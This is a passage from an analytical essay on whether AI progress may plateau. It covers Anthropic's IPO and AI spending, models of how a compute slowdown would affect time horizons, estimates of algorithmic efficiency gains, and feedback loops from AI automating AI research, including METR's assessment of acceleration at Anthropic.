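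Anthropic's headline losses are much larger than these but are a poor measure of its business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value along with Anthropic's valuation, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

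OpenAI's losses are harder to judge. In late 2025, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three quarters of its expected revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). That forecast is a year old, and revenue has changed a great deal since.

### Anthropic's flotation and the November sell-off

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83 each, began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in any flotation, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the closing price, according to The Paypers, or $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and investors have rights to but do not yet hold.

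The Nasdaq index had already lost over 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after a scandal on 12 November, and by 20 November Nvidia's shares had dropped to $124.50, about half their 12-month high. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November and its shares rose 31.5% in a day, but they soon lost almost half of that gain. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price on 24 November.

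The slide in AI stocks is weak evidence about AI's commercial prospects, let alone its technical ones. HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data* lists high interest rates, the prospect of tighter regulation after the midterm elections, and doubts about returns on data centres among the causes. The bond market is more worrying for companies that need to borrow. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos* reports that lenders stayed cautious even during Nvidia's rally. CoreWeave, a data-centre company, issued notes in April that traded near 72 cents on the dollar on 25 November, so it would probably have to offer a much higher interest rate to borrow again.

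Share prices can fall without companies cancelling construction, and the big four's spending plans for 2026 had hardly changed by the end of October. But PYMNTS cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one large data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months.

### Whether revenue will pay for more growth

Those who expect revenue to fund further spending on AI can point to how quickly customers are spending more. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and its computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Curiosity about a new product is unlikely to explain that increase.

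The companies that own the data centres are also earning more. Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that quarterly revenue rose 103% at Google's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's. Amazon's grew 39%. Together the three cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025. None of the 180 technology executives that PYMNTS surveyed in the summer planned to cut their AI budgets. The potential market is very large. American employers pay workers about $16 trillion a year, roughly half of national output. If AI companies earned a tenth of that for doing some of the same work, their revenue would be more than twice the big four's capital spending in 2026.

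The case against continued growth starts from how much the equipment has to earn. If it lasts five years and its owners want a 10% annual return, the $730 billion of 2026 spending has to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. If spending grows another 84% in 2027, the new equipment has to bring in $350 billion a year more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year and OpenAI reportedly takes in $50 billion, before either pays its costs. Adding the clouds' extra revenue to this would count some money twice, because developers pay cloud companies for computing. Some of that money also came from the suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Nvidia finances data centres that buy its chips.

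Anthropic's growth has also slowed. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 147% to 47%. It made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter, then went back to a loss. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue. Anthropic can pay that from the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held before the flotation, but it could not meet the whole commitment without much more growth.

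Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year. Another year at that rate would take Anthropic's annualised revenue above $300 billion, which would remove most doubts about the spending of 2026 but would not be enough to sustain the trend in spending until 2030. AI would have to take over a sizeable share of the economy's work within about four years to sustain it, and judging by records of real work at OpenAI, the company's agents still seem far too unreliable for most unsupervised jobs. Spending seems more likely to grow for a few more years at a falling rate than to collapse immediately or grow at 84% for another four years.

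### How much a slowdown would delay progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimates what slower growth in compute would do to time horizons. The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, λ determines how much algorithmic progress speeds up when researchers run more experiments, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find.

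If experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic progress (A) settles at λ/β times that rate. A slowdown in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, because training runs grow more slowly and algorithms improve more slowly. Halving the growth rates of both training and experimental compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

This proportionality holds exactly only if F is a power law. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested that on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained in nearly the same way. On logarithmic scales, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line, and its slope implies that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. But they tested only two families and inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat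 at the top.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, under which growth in compute slows after about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

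Later milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. The last row uses a version of F that flattens, a possibility for which the Llama and Qwen results offer slight support.

Recent progress has been faster than the model predicts. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the estimated slope gives a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the trend up to 2025. A doubling time of four months would require effective compute to grow almost 100-fold a year. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may have added gains that the slope does not capture, so the dates in the forecast are probably too late. The delays could still be about right if those gains also depend on growing budgets.

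How much a spending slowdown matters therefore depends largely on whether algorithmic progress needs more compute. Suppose budgets grow only with the economy, at 5% a year, while computation per dollar keeps improving by 49%. Training compute would then grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled every year, progress would continue at 57% of its earlier pace, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to seven months. Under the model, in which algorithmic progress does need more compute, progress would fall to 28% of its earlier pace, with a doubling time of 14 months.

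Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. If compute growth halves while staff numbers keep rising 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Kwa and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025, predicting that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and that developers would partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms.

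### What would survive a funding slump

If investors stopped paying for new data centres, the existing ones would almost certainly keep running. Chips that draw one kilowatt cost about $17,000 to buy, but their electricity costs only about $700 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The purchase price is already spent, so even a bankrupt owner's creditors would do better to rent out the chips than to switch them off. Rents would probably fall, which would help universities and any developer that still had cash.

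Computing capacity would also keep growing for a while. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year, so if annual sales halved, the stock would still grow 30% that year. Companies would probably finish many of the data centres already under construction, so a fall in funding might not affect the largest training runs for a year or two.

If spending stopped growing, trained models would remain available and keep getting cheaper to run. Researchers could finish many projects already under way and apply known methods more widely. Customers might see useful improvements for years even if training runs got no larger.

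A slump would stop or delay data centres that builders had not yet started, and with them the next large increases in training compute. A developer that could no longer raise money would also have a strong reason to move chips from experiments, which earn nothing immediately, to serving paying customers. If Whitfill, Snodin and Becker are right about how algorithms improve, this shift would slow progress even if the developer kept all its chips.

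## How fast algorithms improve, and whether that can last

If spending levels off, most further progress will have to come from better algorithms and data. Published estimates of how fast these improve range from under 2x to about 60x a year. The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls, and reproducing an ability is easier than reaching a new one. Much of the gain at the frontier seems to come from a few designs whose benefits grow with compute. If so, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

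### Measuring efficiency by the compute it saves

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a fixed level of performance and tracking how much less training compute it takes to reach each year. In the classic example, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained later networks to match AlexNet, which set a record for recognising objects in photographs in 2012. They found that by 2019 this took 44 times less compute than in 2012. The compute required had therefore halved about every 15 or 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year.

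This is harder to do for language models, because few old and new models have been given the same tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected the prediction errors of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard samples of text. It replaced the numbers of parameters and tokens in Hoffmann's scaling law with "effective" numbers, which grow by a constant percentage each year even if the real ones stay the same. The best fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3), or fell about 2.7-fold a year. People usually round this to 3x. The interval corresponds to between 1.8x and 6.3x a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range.

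The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. In practice, the developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, which makes the effects of the two easy to confuse in a statistical model. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that algorithms could be improving up to nine times more slowly than estimated. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

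### The frontier estimate of 6x a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used ability on benchmarks instead of prediction error. They measured ability on the scale that became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though in different units, and assumed that:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k determines how much ability a given multiple of compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of Llama models, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. They then used this value to calculate b for each leading model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. That has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

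The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

If k is small, extra compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it is attributed to algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues do not know why k is so low for Llama 3.1 and trust that estimate less than the others.

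If the central estimate is right, better algorithms and data have supplied slightly more than half of progress at the frontier. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have come without any extra compute. By the paper's conversion from ability to METR's time horizon, the horizon would then double about every seven and a half months on fixed compute, instead of every four. Given the uncertainty in k, the doubling time could be anywhere from four and a half months to almost two years. Progress would continue even at the slowest of these rates, but the calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if compute stopped growing.

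### Catching up is easier than leading

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each of a range of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the study tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score and 57-fold a year on a weighted average.

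As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks. A tenfold reduction in training compute over 7.5 months is about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length and costs more to run, so part of its advantage comes from using more compute on each answer.

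The results are also very noisy, with rates at individual scores ranging from 2x to 30,000x a year. At one score, the first model recorded was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Nobody made a huge algorithmic advance in that week, so xAI had probably used more compute than it needed to. A critic suspected that such wasteful models accounted for the whole result, but removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average only to 44x and left the median at 16x. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. The critic's forecast for the same test was fairly close, working out at about 13x.

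Developers catch up quickly partly because they can train their models to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities while using 3% of the compute. The leading developer has no better model to imitate. A developer that is catching up also knows that the goal is achievable, and may know roughly how the leader did it.

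| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of text, pretraining only | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark ability of leading models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |

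The catch-up rate helps predict how soon many developers will have an ability that only one has now. Whether AI reaches a plateau depends on the frontier rate, which is lower and harder to measure. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. At the frontier, compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the models the paper covers, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed only 7.5x. This gives algorithms a much smaller role than Ho's 2025 estimate did. But the 7.5x leaves out methods that developers keep to themselves, and the paper finds that developers can differ by up to 61x in the compute they need for the same ability.

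### A few designs, used at larger scale

A rate of 10x a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is odd because, as Epoch AI points out, the two models' designs are not very different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations to find the source of the gains. They ran *ablation experiments*, which undo one improvement in a working model and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They used a small *Transformer*, the design behind almost all current language models. It dates from 2017 and replaced the *LSTM* (long short-term memory), a network that processes text one token at a time. The improvements they tested included the way the model represents word order and the algorithm that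 adjusts its parameters. For most of them, undoing the improvement less than doubled the compute needed.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, should have made a model 21.7x more efficient, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9x more efficient. Including other studies' figures for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76x. Ho's 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

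To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total (in logarithms) |
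|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Hoffmann's balance of parameters and data in place of Kaplan's | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain, and both help more at larger scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought a gain of only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would bring in that time.

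*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) takes the more common view that efficiency gains come mostly from many small improvements that build on one another. The ablations are good evidence against this for pretraining at small scale. The 352x figure is much less certain, because Gundlach's LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better, although the two large changes still account for most of the gain if the estimated difference in scaling is off by 25%. The study measures pretraining loss and stops at 2023, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning or reasoning.

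### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) contrasts Llama 2, which trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, which trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 scores much higher on benchmarks, but Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, more accurately.

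In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much better data and better training recipes each contribute to efficiency. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data improved efficiency by 12x and better recipes by 3.7x. Together they improved it by about 15x, or 1.57x a year, so these gains overlapped too.

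This is well below 3x a year, partly because the runs were too small to benefit from innovations that help at scale. Patel and Han think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible, for instance by preventing training from becoming unstable. Small-scale tests of efficiency don't measure this benefit.

If data has contributed most, progress may depend on gains that will run out. Most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. Larger models may also gain less from strict filtering, because they can learn from mediocre text and need more text than strict filtering leaves. However, Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. Developers also spend billions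 of dollars on data, including new reinforcement learning tasks that a comparison of web datasets doesn't capture.

### What slower compute growth would do

A design that scales better can produce steady measured progress without any new ideas. Suppose the reducible loss is a/C^p for an LSTM with compute C and b/c^q for a Transformer with compute c. They perform equally well when a/C^p = b/c^q, and solving this for the Transformer's saving gives:

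C/c ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

The saving is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, and increases with compute if q is larger, as Gundlach and colleagues found. In their extrapolation, modern Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The saving is therefore roughly proportional to C^0.35 (ln 1.63/ln 4.1), so one can calculate how fast it would grow if compute grew at other rates.

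| Growth in compute per year | Growth in measured efficiency per year, with no new ideas |
|---|---|
| 5x | 1.75x |
| 4.1x | 1.63x |
| 2.5x | 1.37x |
| 1.6x | 1.18x |
| 1x | none |

The 2.5x row is the growth rate of the world's AI chips, and the 1.6x row is the rate that would remain if budgets grew only as fast as the economy. At 1.6x, this part of algorithmic progress would nearly disappear, because it depends on compute growth. The same series of models shows a constant 2x advantage when measured against an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM. Forecasts that assume slower compute growth but keep algorithmic progress at 3x a year are therefore probably too optimistic, even before accounting for the compute researchers need for experiments.

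A lack of compute could also prevent researchers from finding new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas can look bad at small scale but work well at large scale, and researchers with little compute would discard them.

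*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing. But it also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to get larger. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how much they would find, because leading developers have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

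### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even with plenty of compute, each improvement may take more research than the last. The best-known evidence for this comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divide progress into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 35% growth a year. This rate stayed fairly steady from the early 1970s to 2014, but research effort, which they measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, rose 18-fold. If 18 times the effort produces the same growth rate, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by about 7% a year. They also found declines in research productivity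 in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

Moore's law also shows that falling research productivity need not cause a plateau. The chip industry kept progress steady for decades by increasing its research effort about 7% a year, which it could afford.

Research effort has grown much faster in AI than in chips. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of a compute slowdown, staff numbers grow 60% a year, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of 110% a year in software researchers. If efficiency has improved at a steady 3x a year, these rates imply that research productivity has fallen by 38% to 52% a year. Efficiency has doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort in chips, compared with between 1.5 and 2.3 times in AI.

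These figures probably exaggerate the decline. Many new employees work on products, and rival companies duplicate much of each other's research because they keep their best methods secret. Progress may also have sped up. Ho's 2024 model assumes a constant rate, so it can't show whether the rate changed. But if the rate rose from 3x to 10x a year, it roughly doubled on a logarithmic scale, which would offset only 12 to 19 months of growth in research effort.

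Experiment compute makes the comparison harder to interpret. It has grown along with the number of researchers, so the total resources behind each advance have risen faster than headcount alone. If compute limits research, hiring adds little, and output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find. Because both inputs have grown together, it is hard to tell from past data whether compute is the limit or ideas are getting harder to find.

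Either way, AI research depends on inputs that can't grow this fast for long. A field of 10,000 researchers that grew 1.6-fold a year would pass a million in ten years. In the model of algorithmic progress from the previous section, if research effort has grown at a steady rate n (in logarithms) and then stops growing, the rate of progress falls as follows:

g(t) = g₀/(1 + λnt)

Here g₀ is the rate before the freeze, t is the time since then and λ measures how strongly effort affects progress. If λ is 1, progress would fall to half its earlier rate after 15 years in chips, but after only 16 to 26 months in AI. A lower λ would lengthen both times. AI systems could in principle take over the research and keep effort growing, which would change this calculation.

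### New methods when old ones tire

The opposing argument is that researchers have repeatedly found new methods when the gains from existing ones shrank. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when OpenAI's base models were improving little at predicting text. Epoch AI estimates that, on some benchmarks, early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to roughly 10x more training compute. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend in model ability would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model.

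There is also a plausible reason for algorithms to keep improving. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that when diminishing returns make the next step more expensive, the field concentrates on finding efficiency gains. Researchers have the strongest incentive to look for a new method when the old one gives disappointing results.

The record is too short to support much of a forecast, though. There were three large changes between 2012 and 2024, or one every four years, if we count the Transformer in 2017, Hoffmann's scaling law in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next five years is e^(−5/4), or 29%. But with only three events, the 95% interval for the rate puts that chance anywhere between 3% and 77%. The three changes were also chosen in hindsight, and Hoffmann's law corrected a mistake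 that developers can't correct again.

The changes were also too small to replace growth in compute. On the figures above, they gave gains of 352x, 3.7x and 10x, or about 13,000x together. That gain took twelve years to arrive, but if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, it equals less than four years of growth. Most of the Transformer's share depended on scaling it up.

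Other fields have a longer record of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues cite a study of over 100 families of algorithms, which found that 30% to 43% improved faster than hardware on moderately large problems, while many others stagnated. Linear programming, a standard method for planning problems, is a mature field that still makes progress. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made its software nine times faster, or about 12% a year. If AI algorithms slowed to a similar rate, research would still produce new ideas every year, but progress at the frontier would depend almost entirely on compute.

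The next large advance in algorithms may require larger models. Epoch AI thinks training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the method became very valuable at the scale of GPT-4. If other methods also depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would delay them just when developers needed them most.

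## Whether AI doing AI research can offset diminishing returns

Human research effort in AI can't keep growing at its recent rate for long, but AI systems may be able to make up the difference. They already speed up work at the leading companies. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. A speed-up of that size could make up for a levelling-off in spending if better algorithms don't require ever more compute, but would fall well short if they do.

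### How the feedback loop works

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the way AI can improve AI into three stages:

- Better models do more of the labour in AI research.
- More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on experiments and therefore on chips.
- More research effort produces better models.

The number *r* describes how much research effort improves models. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

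Suppose AI has taken over all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and doubling efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. If r is 2, efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort grows 1.41-fold (the square root of two). Each doubling then needs 1.41 times as much work as the previous one, but the automated workforce is twice as large, so it takes only 71% as long. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to grow fourfold before efficiency doubles. Each doubling needs four times as much work from a workforce that has only doubled, so it takes twice as long. In general:

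time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 96 months | 510 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 12 months | 12 years |
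| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

Growth at an r of 2 can't continue for long, because infinitely many doublings would fit into just over 20 months. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions typically slow such *hyperbolic growth* well before that point, bending the curve into an S. An r below 1 doesn't necessarily mean a plateau soon, either. At 0.8, the pace of progress takes almost three years to halve.

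#### Scarce compute for experiments

Automating researchers' labour does not give them more chips for experiments. A simple way to include this is:

research effort = labour^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

Here α is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, doubling the labour on a fixed number of chips raises research effort only 1.41-fold. Suppose r is 1.5. If only labour mattered, each doubling of efficiency would take 79% as long as the previous one. With α at 0.5, each doubling takes 12% longer than the previous one, so the loop slows down even though r is above 1. When compute is scarce, progress speeds up only if r × α is above 1.

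Waiting for experiments could also limit the speed-up more than this formula implies. If a project takes six months of thinking and programming and six months of waiting for results, AI that did all the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed.

### What past progress implies about the loop

On the figures in the previous section, efficiency has doubled between 1.5 and 2.3 times for each doubling of research staff. If staff growth alone explained those gains, r would be well above 1, which implies a strong feedback loop. But experiment compute has also grown and contributed to the gains.

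The table gives the strength of the loop under different assumptions. It assumes that research staff grew 1.6-fold a year and experiment compute grew fivefold, the same rate as training compute. If staff and compute are weighted equally, research effort grew by √(1.6 × 5), or about 2.8-fold, a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, r is ln 3/ln 2.8, or about 1.06. Multiplying r by an α of 0.5 gives a strength of 0.53.

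| Efficiency gain per year | Only labour matters (α = 1) | Equal weights (α = 0.5) | Compute matters most (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.3 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 6x | 3.8 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 10x | 4.9 | 1.11 | 0.43 |

Published estimates of efficiency gains cover this whole range, and nobody has measured α well. Informed people can therefore look at the same history and disagree about whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

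The calculation also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the labour AI can supply. This is probably too pessimistic, because a better model can do work that no number of weaker ones could. If doubling efficiency tripled useful labour, every figure in the table would rise by 58%, and the 0.53 would become 0.84.

### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, that implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which is close to the lowest figure in the table. His estimate comes from a different model, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

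He points to the gap between benchmarks and real research, and to the sharply diminishing returns from running more agents at once. Steady progress has also required exponentially more resources. As improvements get harder to find, developers may need all the gains from better AI just to maintain that pace.

This last point is probably Naam's most useful contribution to the debate about a plateau. If he is right, research automation could already be helping a lot without visibly speeding up progress, because it would be offsetting diminishing returns. A steady trend would then be weak evidence that AI contributes little to research, and progress would slow if AI stopped taking over more of the work.

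Naam does not expect a plateau soon. He predicts very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion. He also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, finds it cogent but thinks it rests on many assumptions.

One of Naam's supporting claims was that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, which appeared less than six weeks later, provides evidence that progress at one leading company has sped up considerably, though it doesn't show runaway acceleration.

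### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at the company's invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

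METR saw information that AI companies normally keep secret. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

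METR explains that a marked acceleration would have been surprising because of diminishing returns and because the field depends on growing compute. Anthropic would probably have needed a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up anyway.

#### The 1.9x estimate

METR's main measurement is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), so they now improve about as much in one year as they used to in two. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

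METR's figure also depends on models that outsiders can't test. It is higher than the 1.7x Anthropic had estimated in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Thezvi concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace.

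When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4x. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement and favour the lower figure. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rivals' scores would then overstate their models' abilities, and including them could hide some real acceleration, which would favour the higher figure.

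Most METR staff on the project estimated a speed-up of about 2x for well-specified tasks, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and because AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

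#### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had reached a similar figure before METR finished. In August it wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

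The difference between slightly under and slightly over two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company commits to extra precautions once progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its review of Anthropic's risk report or see the unredacted version. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

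### How much of the speed-up came from AI

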